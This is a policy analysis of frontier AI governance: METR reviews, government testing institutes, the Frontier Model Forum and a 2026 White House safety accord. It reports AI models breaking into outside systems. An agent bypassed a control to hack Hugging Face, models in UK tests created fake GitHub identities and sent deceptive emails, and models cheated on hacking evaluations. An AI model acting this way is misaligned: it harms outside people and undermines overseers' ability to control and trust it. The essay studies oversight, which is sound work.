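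METR's review of part of Anthropic's August report gives an idea of what an outsider can establish. In that part, Anthropic argued that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The reviewers made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept their conclusions.

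The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

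If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do much damage, the next model, which may be only months away, will need a new safety argument.

More access does not settle everything either. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and much other data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the risk had been low in July, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

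Even a developer can miss what is in its own records. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its security tests and found three of the four break-ins. It came across the transcripts that led it to the fourth only while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins as serious.

The difficulty of verification affects trust and forum rules most. The Nepalese villagers who supervised forest guards could check their work by walking into the forest and counting stumps, whereas those who monitor frontier AI have to search millions of transcripts for something nobody has fully defined.

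### Grounds for optimism

Frontier AI has few developers, which makes collaboration easier than it was for farmers or chemical firms. King and Lenox studied about 1,500 chemical firms, whereas Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's assessment in early 2026. In a small group, each firm's conduct has more effect on whether a new law passes. Even in the hypothetical five-firm industry, though, firms gained so little from keeping the promise that fierce competition could easily wipe out the gain.

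These firms also deal repeatedly with the same people. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in October 2025, May 2026, October 2026 and November 2026. Anthropic shared unredacted drafts for the first of these, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the May review, METR wrote that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. It also found the report's evidence inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of evidence from elsewhere. Five months later, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access.

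That looks a lot like Ansell and Gash's cycle. METR could have punished Anthropic with a harsher verdict, and Anthropic could have shut METR out, but they went on to work together more closely. The Southwest Airlines case shows how such closeness can lead to capture. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. That addresses one route to capture, but not people's reluctance to embarrass colleagues they see every day.

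People move between organisations too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, notes that three people who worked on it are now at Anthropic, OpenAI and a California state agency. A former colleague who now works for the other side can explain what an official is worried about, and may know which questions a company would rather avoid. These ties also create a risk of capture, but familiarity does not always make people credulous. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written papers with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that in many cases the companies had not deployed safeguards internally.

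A serious accident at one developer could also hurt the others, as the nuclear operators behind INPO feared in their own industry. Accidents seem to change behaviour even when no law requires it. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would slow its model development after an agent it was testing hacked another AI firm, Hugging Face. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some training to improve safety after a run of incidents.

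Those companies were responding to their own incidents. Nobody has yet shown that one AI developer's accident makes a competitor more careful. The best evidence that one firm's accident also hurts others in its industry still comes from Barnett and King's study of chemical firms.

Public concern could put real pressure on companies that share a reputation. Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost daily. Companies are also disclosing failures that critics can cite. The August report revealed that the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on chats with contractors for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) puts the number of chats at 133 million. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists other disclosures, including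 that agents had access to sensitive resources while running without monitoring or restrictions.

AI companies are better known than chemical firms were after Bhopal, so a careful one may have a better chance of getting credit for its care. But public attention doesn't always go to the most serious problem. Most press coverage led with Anthropic raising its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although The Next Web thought the missing filters were more serious.

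### Which findings carry over

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to frontier AI. Scott estimated a 22% drop in phosphorus, but that gives no reason to expect a similar drop in AI accidents. The mechanisms carry over better, because they depend on incentives rather than on anything specific to water. An AI company that can avoid a forum by lobbying has the same reason to do so as an irrigation district, and a monitor who answers only to the party being monitored has the same reason to be lenient in either setting.

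Nuclear power and aviation resemble frontier AI in having expert operators, technical hazards and rare but severe accidents, though they differ in having strong regulators that can shut an operator down. The watershed cases provide better data but resemble frontier AI less. None of the collaborations studied had to represent a worldwide public, so they offer no comparison for that part of overseeing frontier AI.

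Ansell and Gash's propositions give mixed support for collaborative governance of frontier AI. It needs ongoing cooperation, which favours collaboration under their ninth proposition. But the public has little power, which counts against collaboration under the first, and AI companies have good alternatives to collaborating, which counts against it under the second.

### Should binding rules come first?

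Most of the six differences make voluntary cooperation harder. Competition gives firms more to lose by keeping a promise, secrecy and poor verification make them less likely to be caught breaking one, and the people who would suffer most are not part of the negotiations. On this view, governments should legislate first and leave the details to collaboration, much as the Nevada ruling on the desert tortoise came before the bargaining. Mengesha's account of why firms invest too little in resilience supports this view. Everyone benefits from resilience, but the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for emergency capacity.

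The opposing view is that legislators don't know what rules to write. *Trust but Verify* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench policies that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. It proposes letting companies design their own safeguards, because they hold much of the expertise, while requiring them to disclose evidence that government can check. California's frontier AI law follows this approach.

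Cotra wants enforced technical standards for the whole industry, but thinks the groundwork is missing because companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify cleanly. Outside investigators should therefore concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

Mengesha proposes a halfway arrangement in which a public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file a plan saying what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For example, if a model copied itself onto rented servers, the cloud provider might plan to cut them off once the developer confirmed the copy, while the developer might plan to confirm it once the provider sent its logs. The authority could see from the plans, before any such incident, that each would wait for the other.

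Mengesha thinks that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially, and responds to the objection about enforcement by arguing that an imperfect scheme now is better than a perfect one later. But Mengesha admits that companies could file plans they don't intend to follow. The proposal also includes bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act, and these would be hard to administer without some legal force.

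The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because "knowledge" covers two things. Developers know what they are doing, such as which filters are running and what their agents have broken into. But nobody, including the developers, yet knows reliably what makes a powerful model safe. A legislature needs to know that to prescribe a safeguard, but it can require companies to report serious incidents, keep records and let qualified outsiders inspect them without either kind of knowledge.

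That makes a good case for binding rules on disclosure and access now, while leaving the content of safety standards to a more collaborative process until the science improves. Binding rules would also help with several of the other conditions, because everyone in the forum would be arguing from better evidence and a company could no longer gain by disclosing less than its competitors. But like Responsible Care's outside certification, a disclosure law would achieve little if nobody had both the power and the will to act on what the companies disclosed.

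## AI safety institutes and government testing

Some governments already test frontier models before public release, with the companies' permission. In the UK, the AI Security Institute does this testing. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Biden administration set up a US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

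CAISI seems to have changed its name again. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK institute calls an American partner the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". The new name would fit President Trump's campaign to replace "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*

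### From agreement to published result

1. The agreement. A company signs a memorandum with the government that sets the terms. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the first American agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Signing is voluntary. The UK institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

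2. The access. Under the May agreements CAISI can test a model before and after its release, and the company may supply a version with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. An ordinary model will often refuse to write a computer virus. A tester who gets only refusals can't tell what the model would do for somebody who found a way round them.

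3. The tests. Many of them cover hacking, chemistry and biology. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. Harder tests simulate a whole attack on a network, in which each step depends on the one before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the UK institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. Testers also attack the safeguards, to see how much work it takes to get a forbidden answer.

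4. The feedback. The institute tells the company what it found, and the company decides what to fix and whether to release the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the UK institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in this way. The findings also inform the government's dealings with national security partners and other countries, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

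5. Publication. The UK institute publishes reports on some of the models it tests. In December 2025 it also published a general report on trends, based on research on more than 30 frontier systems. Outsiders can't tell what it has left out. CAISI has published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek, but the American cyber benchmark that President Trump ordered in June is secret.

### The American record in 2026

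The May agreements marked a shift for an administration that had put fast innovation ahead of guardrails. They came a day after reports that it was considering clearing new models before release. CAISI was also in some disorder, as its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom the administration reportedly pushed out after four days.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It requires agencies to build a classified benchmark of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also requires officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a covered model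 for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order rules out any compulsory licence. It also leaves CAISI without a clear role, since the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, is only one of several bodies the lead agencies must consult. Because the benchmark measures only hacking ability, a model that is unusually good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking could fall outside the order.

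The same month, the government put export controls on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this effectively took them off the market. Anthropic could offer the models again after working with officials to strengthen their security. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. That is probably the same episode. A ban covering all foreign nationals would explain how an export rule could stop sales at home, since a company can't easily check every user's nationality.

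The government had no formal licensing system, but for Anthropic the controls worked much like one while they lasted. Other companies cooperated in July. Officials worked closely with OpenAI before it launched GPT-5.6, and Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. A company that had seen what happened to Anthropic might well hesitate to refuse a voluntary review.

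### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the companies agreed to it.

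Most of what outsiders know comes from people familiar with those talks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, though neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments that keep detailed access logs, and the company's own employees may have only limited use of them. The limit on employee use would be an advance if it works as reported, because most earlier proposals ignored the risks of a company using an unreleased model internally.

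Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, seem to be outside the framework. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that they didn't know whether they could submit a model. They worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that a few large firms are shaping the rules in private. The exclusion could also help them, since they would face fewer obstacles than the leading developers. But it is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the UK institute found this summer that two recent open models could hack about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

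Outside experts objected mostly to the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants stricter rules, said that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only the companies have read it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, complained from the other side of the regulation debate that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. The critics' agreement about secrecy is more telling because they disagree about how much regulation there should be. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to take over the work.

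The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA director both sets the threshold for a covered model and judges which models cross it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It also notes that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

The government gave few reasons for the secrecy. It can classify the benchmark because a public list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass, but that argument doesn't cover the framework, which the order does not classify. The only explanation a White House official gave Axios was that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. The framework was still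 unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Britain loses access for 17 days

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until American agencies had tested them. This time officials explained that they wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, and one said the policy applied "because they're American companies". Anthropic had already held back its Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly (2026) counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

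The White House dropped the request 17 days later, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Two days before the reversal, Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents, so the administration was also becoming less opposed to binding rules.

The security argument supports a short delay and secure handling. If a model can find flaws in American government software, every extra organisation that holds it is another place from which it could be stolen. But this doesn't explain why an ally with three years of testing experience should have to wait for each review to end. The two countries could test side by side, as they did in 2024, when the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model before release.

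### Best practice first, standards later

On 12 October the UK institute published a plan to develop best practice with AI developers, following the Prime Minister's promise at the United Nations in September to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argues that AI has progressed faster than several of the practices for managing its risks, and that some risks now appear while a company is still developing a model. It wants to identify the most urgent technical practices, work them out with developers and others, and let the results inform formal standards later. It says explicitly that it does not seek to mandate anything. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published in December, explains how to monitor AI systems and where best practice could help, and may be an early part of this work.

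Starting with shared practices makes sense while nobody knows which safeguards work, because developers can change a practice faster than a government can change a law. Companies also have a reason to join, since those that help write the practice will have a head start if it becomes a standard.

The main danger is that companies could write practices as vague as the chemical industry's Responsible Care codes, which let each firm set its own targets. "Monitor your agents" would be too vague, but an outsider could check whether a company followed "Have a monitor read every action an agent takes with access to customer data, and publish how often the monitor was down." The government could also strengthen the process by promising in advance to propose any agreed practice as a draft standard, much as American agencies can do with a negotiated rule.

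### Do the institutes meet the definition?

The table compares three arrangements against Ansell and Gash's six criteria. The third is the institutes' network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members come from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

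| Criterion | UK testing | US testing and framework | International network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body starts it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Non-state parties take part | Yes, the companies | Yes, the companies | Only as guests at some meetings |
| They help to decide | On access, but not jointly on safety | Partly, in choosing trusted partners | No |
| Formal forum that meets as a group | No, one company at a time | One known group meeting | Yes |
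| Aims at consensus | No | Unclear | Yes, on testing methods |
| Public matter | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of them meets the definition. The two national systems are mostly bilateral deals, and the network is a forum, but its members are all public bodies. The network would fit Emerson and colleagues' broader definition. The UK best-practice plan could come closest if the institute brings in developers and outsiders and lets them decide on the text together.

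Findings about watershed groups therefore apply only loosely to these bodies. The five conditions are still worth checking because each affects whether companies will keep cooperating.

### Rating the five conditions

These ratings are judgements, and the evidence on the network is thin.

| Condition | UK institute | US testing | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons to take part | Moderate | Strong for big firms, weak for small ones | Moderate |
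| Balanced power and knowledge | Moderate | Weak | Moderate |
| Trust | Fairly strong | Weak | Moderate |
| Suitable leadership | Strong | Weak | Unclear |
| Sound forum rules | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

Testing lets companies learn about flaws before criminals do, from government testers who can draw on national security information that private evaluators may never see. Testing also takes time. If a developer surpasses its own best model about every ten weeks, as Anthropic did earlier in 2026, a full 30-day review takes up about two-fifths of that period, unless it runs alongside the company's own final checks.

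In the United States, the threat of export controls gives developers a strong additional reason to accept that burden. Britain has no comparable threat and most of the leading developers are outside its jurisdiction, so it relies on goodwill. In September, Anthropic complied with a request from its own government. Members of the network save effort by sharing methods, but none has to share models.

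The balance between government and companies is better in Britain than one might expect. The institute's testers know enough to challenge a company on technical points, though the company still chooses whether they see the model. In the United States, companies may not know the threshold for a covered model, because the order allows the government to share it only "as appropriate". Small developers know less than large ones, and the public knows almost nothing. People whom a model might harm are not represented in either country. The network includes Kenya as well as richer countries, but not China, whose open models are among the strongest.

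Trust between the UK institute and the companies has had time to build. They have repeated the cycle of testing and feedback since 2023, and the institute has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It has also admitted mistakes, as discussed below. The American government renegotiated its two oldest agreements, replaced the head of its testing body within days and took one company's products off the market. Companies may comply after such actions, but they have little reason to volunteer awkward information. Short and Toffel found that facilities were less likely to keep promises made under an explicit threat.

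Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the UK institute is well placed to lead as an honest broker because neither AI superpower created it. Its technical standing also helps, since other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, its free testing software. But it is less neutral than a hired mediator would be, because it belongs to a government that hopes to earn money from an AI assurance industry. In Washington, several agencies share the work, and Nolan reports that an assortment of officials will run the reviews, so companies have no clear convenor to build trust with.

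Rules are the weakest point in both countries. The American framework is not public. In Britain, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The network has done a little better, finishing its first guidance on good testing practice in July, when members met in Seoul with industry and civil society groups. That is a small win in Ansell and Gash's sense, though it is harder to agree on what to do about a bad result.

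### How good are the testers?

The UK institute has tested its own tools as well as the models, and its published results suggest that testing is harder than it seemed. Its researchers found models cheating in all of their evaluations of hacking ability. They also found that models score differently when testers allow them more computing power. If a tester stops after $100 of computing and a criminal would spend $10,000, the test will make the model look safer than it is.

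In July 2026 the institute had an accident of its own during hacking tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so that the tests would resemble real attacks.

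The institute published an incident report and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Later that month it published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did.

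The accident was embarrassing for a body whose job is to find such risks, and it happened at a bad time. From August until 11 October, the institute had paused its most dangerous tests, lost early access to some American models, or, briefly, both. But the institute responded as one would want a developer to. An examiner that publishes its own failures can ask companies to do the same, and readers have some reason to believe its other reports.

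CAISI's technical record is harder to judge. CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading American models at hacking. But the most important judgements under the June order will come from the NSA's classified benchmark, which independent researchers can't check.

### Partner and examiner

The UK institute does research with companies whose models it examines, and it depends on them for access. A harsh report could lead a company to withhold its next model, and that risk can affect how testers word their findings even if no one makes a threat.

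There is no sign so far that the institute has gone easy on anyone. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It has also tested companies' internal monitoring systems by attacking them. These reports are some evidence of its independence, because each one risked annoying a company it relied on. They can't settle the question, though, since a softened or unpublished finding would leave no trace.

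The American conflict of interest is different because the same government promotes, buys and tests AI models. The June order presents testing as part of a policy to promote American AI, and also tells agencies to help hospitals, banks and utilities get covered models where appropriate. An official who finds a serious flaw in a model may have to report it to colleagues who already plan to use that model.

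Working closely with companies also probably helps an examiner learn more, because a company that expects punishment will answer only the questions it has to. American aviation avoids this problem by having NASA, rather than the regulator, collect pilots' safety reports.

### What would have to change

The obvious change for Britain is a law that gives the government a right to test models before release. The parliamentary committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of this power, of compulsory incident reports, and of any power to stop a deployment. A law could make access a condition of selling a model in the UK. But it might not have helped in September, because a company caught between a British duty to share a model and an American export control would probably obey the Americans and leave the British market for a while. Britain would also need an agreement with Washington, ideally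 one that lets both countries test at the same time.

The new powers would be better placed with a separate regulator than with the institute. The institute could then keep working closely with companies as a technical adviser, while the regulator decided what to do when a company and its testers disagreed. However, companies might become more guarded with an adviser whose findings went to a regulator. Clear rules about which findings the institute had to pass on, such as any serious and unfixed danger, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

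Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose relying less on early access to models. The institute would set requirements for private testing firms, and the UK's accreditation service could certify the firms. The institute would also do more research on ways to verify claims about AI. This would use the institute's strengths well, but private testers need access to models too, so they would face the same problem.

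In the United States, the easiest improvement would be to publish the framework and keep only the benchmark secret. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's testing standards, since they have secure facilities and take no money from the developers. It also suggests that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The reviews would take longer, but someone would be more likely to notice an error in the threshold. Officials should also tell smaller and open-source developers whether they can take part, and give outside experts a formal way to comment. One agency should run the process, perhaps CAISI, which already has agreements with five developers.

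The network's members could start by agreeing not to ask companies to withhold a model from another member for longer than a fixed period. The network could also give industry and civil society a vote on its guidance, instead of just inviting them to its meetings. Companies would then help write the tests that governments use on their models, so the network would need rules to stop them from steering the guidance towards tests those models already pass.

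## Industry forums and voluntary pledges

Government testers mostly deal with AI companies one at a time. The companies also work on safety as a group, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In September 2026, six companies also signed safety promises with President Trump. No law requires a company to join the Forum or keep those promises.

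### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum in May 2024. The Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a representative from each of its six members. A new member has to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a documented safety record, and intends to contribute. The Forum defines "frontier" broadly, to cover models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that this lets in more organisations that could help. Even so, the annual report does not list Elon Musk's xAI as a member.

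The executive director, Chris Meserole, answers to an operating board of representatives from the member companies. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations, but it does not lobby, though it did testify on AI security to a House subcommittee in June 2026. Members work together on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the safety frameworks each company writes for itself.

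In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. If one company finds that a certain way of disguising a question gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can warn the others, who can try the same trick on their own models that day. The agreement is voluntary, and Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works. The Forum published a progress update in February 2026.

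Some secrecy makes sense, because a public list of working attacks would help attackers. But without more detail, outsiders can't judge whether companies pass on their most serious findings or only the ones they lose nothing by sharing. Publishing yearly totals of warnings and the time members took to fix each problem would let outsiders learn a good deal without revealing any attack.

The Forum's AI Safety Fund, which pays independent researchers, started in 2023 with more than $10 million from the companies and philanthropic donors. It made its first grants in April 2024 and named new recipients in December 2025. Its starting sum was small for this industry. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) says OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September 2026, about 3,000 times the fund's starting sum.

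Outsiders can read the Forum's technical reports and occasionally comment on its drafts. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 on a framework about jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. It will review the comments "in consultation with our members". This process is useful, but Ansell and Gash would call it consultation, because the companies decide which suggestions to adopt.

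### What rivals may legally share

Competitors who meet to discuss their products must consider competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, regardless of the justification. For most others, they weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Felstead examines worries that AI companies might restrict output, fix prices, divide up markets, or exchange commercially sensitive information.

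Felstead also lists ways developers could collaborate on safety. The risk ratings below are rough judgements based on general antitrust principles, since no court has ruled on such a case.

| What rivals might do | Main worry about competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Warn each other about attacks and jailbreaks | Little, if the warning leaves out customers and prices | Low |
| Test each other's released models | Testers might learn about unreleased products | Low |
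| Report incidents and near misses to each other | A report might reveal how a company trains its models, or its release plans | Low to moderate |
| Share computing power for safety work | Each learns the other's costs and capacity | Moderate |
| Write a common safety standard | The standard might shut out smaller rivals | Moderate |
| Agree to pause development at a danger threshold | The agreement keeps better products off the market | High |

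Companies can share technical warnings with fairly little antitrust risk. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk from testing each other's models also seems manageable, since OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025 and published the results. For joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to weigh the benefits, and it limits damages for companies that notify the government of their project.

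A joint pause is much harder to defend. Felstead mentions a 2023 proposal by Alaga and Schuett for "coordinated pausing", in which developers would stop work when tests revealed dangerous abilities. The developers could argue that the pause protected the public, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which claimed that its ban on competitive bidding prevented unsafe buildings. The Court held that a group can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A company that decides alone to pause doesn't have this problem, although it may lose customers to rivals that carry on.

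Companies also have less guidance than they used to, because in 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they had published in 2000. The same year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what safety coordination the law allows. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case can deter companies even if they would win, and wants new guidance and legal safe harbours.

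The concern about competition law is convincing for a pause, but less so for incident reports. A company that keeps quiet about a security failure may mostly be embarrassed, and it can use competition law as a respectable excuse. Clear guidance would reassure companies that want to share and remove the excuse for those that don't.

### The accord of 29 September 2026

President Trump called AI company leaders to the White House after a series of incidents in which models broke into outside systems. The resulting document is called both the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it, as did the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip-maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also signed. Amazon and Microsoft,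 which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign.

Companies that train and deploy frontier models promise four layers of checks, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

1. Internal controls. The company monitors what its models can do and how well they behave, in training and after release. The monitoring covers hacking, biological and chemical threats. The company also has to make sure that its models do not break into systems in unintended ways.
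2. An internal team. It checks that the controls are "operating as intended" and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, who makes the same check from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and has to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

These layers of oversight might have caught the gap in Anthropic's filters against biological weapons much sooner. The company had intended the filters to run on contractors' chats, so the internal team or the auditor would have had a good chance of noticing that they weren't, and the board committee would then have had to make sure the problem was fixed.

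But the auditor judges a control by whether it does what the company intended. If a company decides that its monitor should read one in ten of its agents' actions, and the monitor does so, the auditor can approve the control even if one in ten is far too few. Responsible Care's outside certification had the same weakness. The accord does at least require outside checks from the start, whereas Responsible Care had none for roughly its first 15 years.

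### Who picks the auditor, and who reads the report?

Each company picks its own auditor. The accord has no list of approved firms and sets no auditor qualifications, minimum access to company records or audit schedule.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how honestly they report. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, found that auditors whom the factories chose and paid regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory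 complied, and the factories then cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show that random assignment alone would be enough. AI models are also harder to check than chimneys, so AI auditors probably have even more room to be lenient.

The audits go to the board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to publish them. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence, but the public would have to rely on the company's account of what the auditor found.

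Breaking the accord carries no penalty either. Trump called it "morally binding". The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a company that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could still face action, but one that quietly let its audits lapse might not.

The companies already had several of the accord's practices in place, and these don't always work, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face had first bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web.

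The six companies also promised to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the accord. Five days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This may be the committee Trump had in mind, but its role in the accord is unclear.

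### A first step or a substitute?

Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed the accord as companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed it, called it only "a start". The disagreement matters because Sacks's view leaves little reason for further rules, while Amodei's suggests they should follow.

Outside government, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, partly welcomed the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thinks the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

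*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) also quotes two critics. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubts that "so much faith in self-policing" is wise when models are getting better and their break-ins more serious. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public bears the consequences of unsafe decisions.

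Pascal has the stronger argument on incentives, but his remedies would take Congress a long time at best, and a company that starts outside audits now will learn something useful from them. The accord does harm only if lawmakers treat it as a reason to do nothing more.

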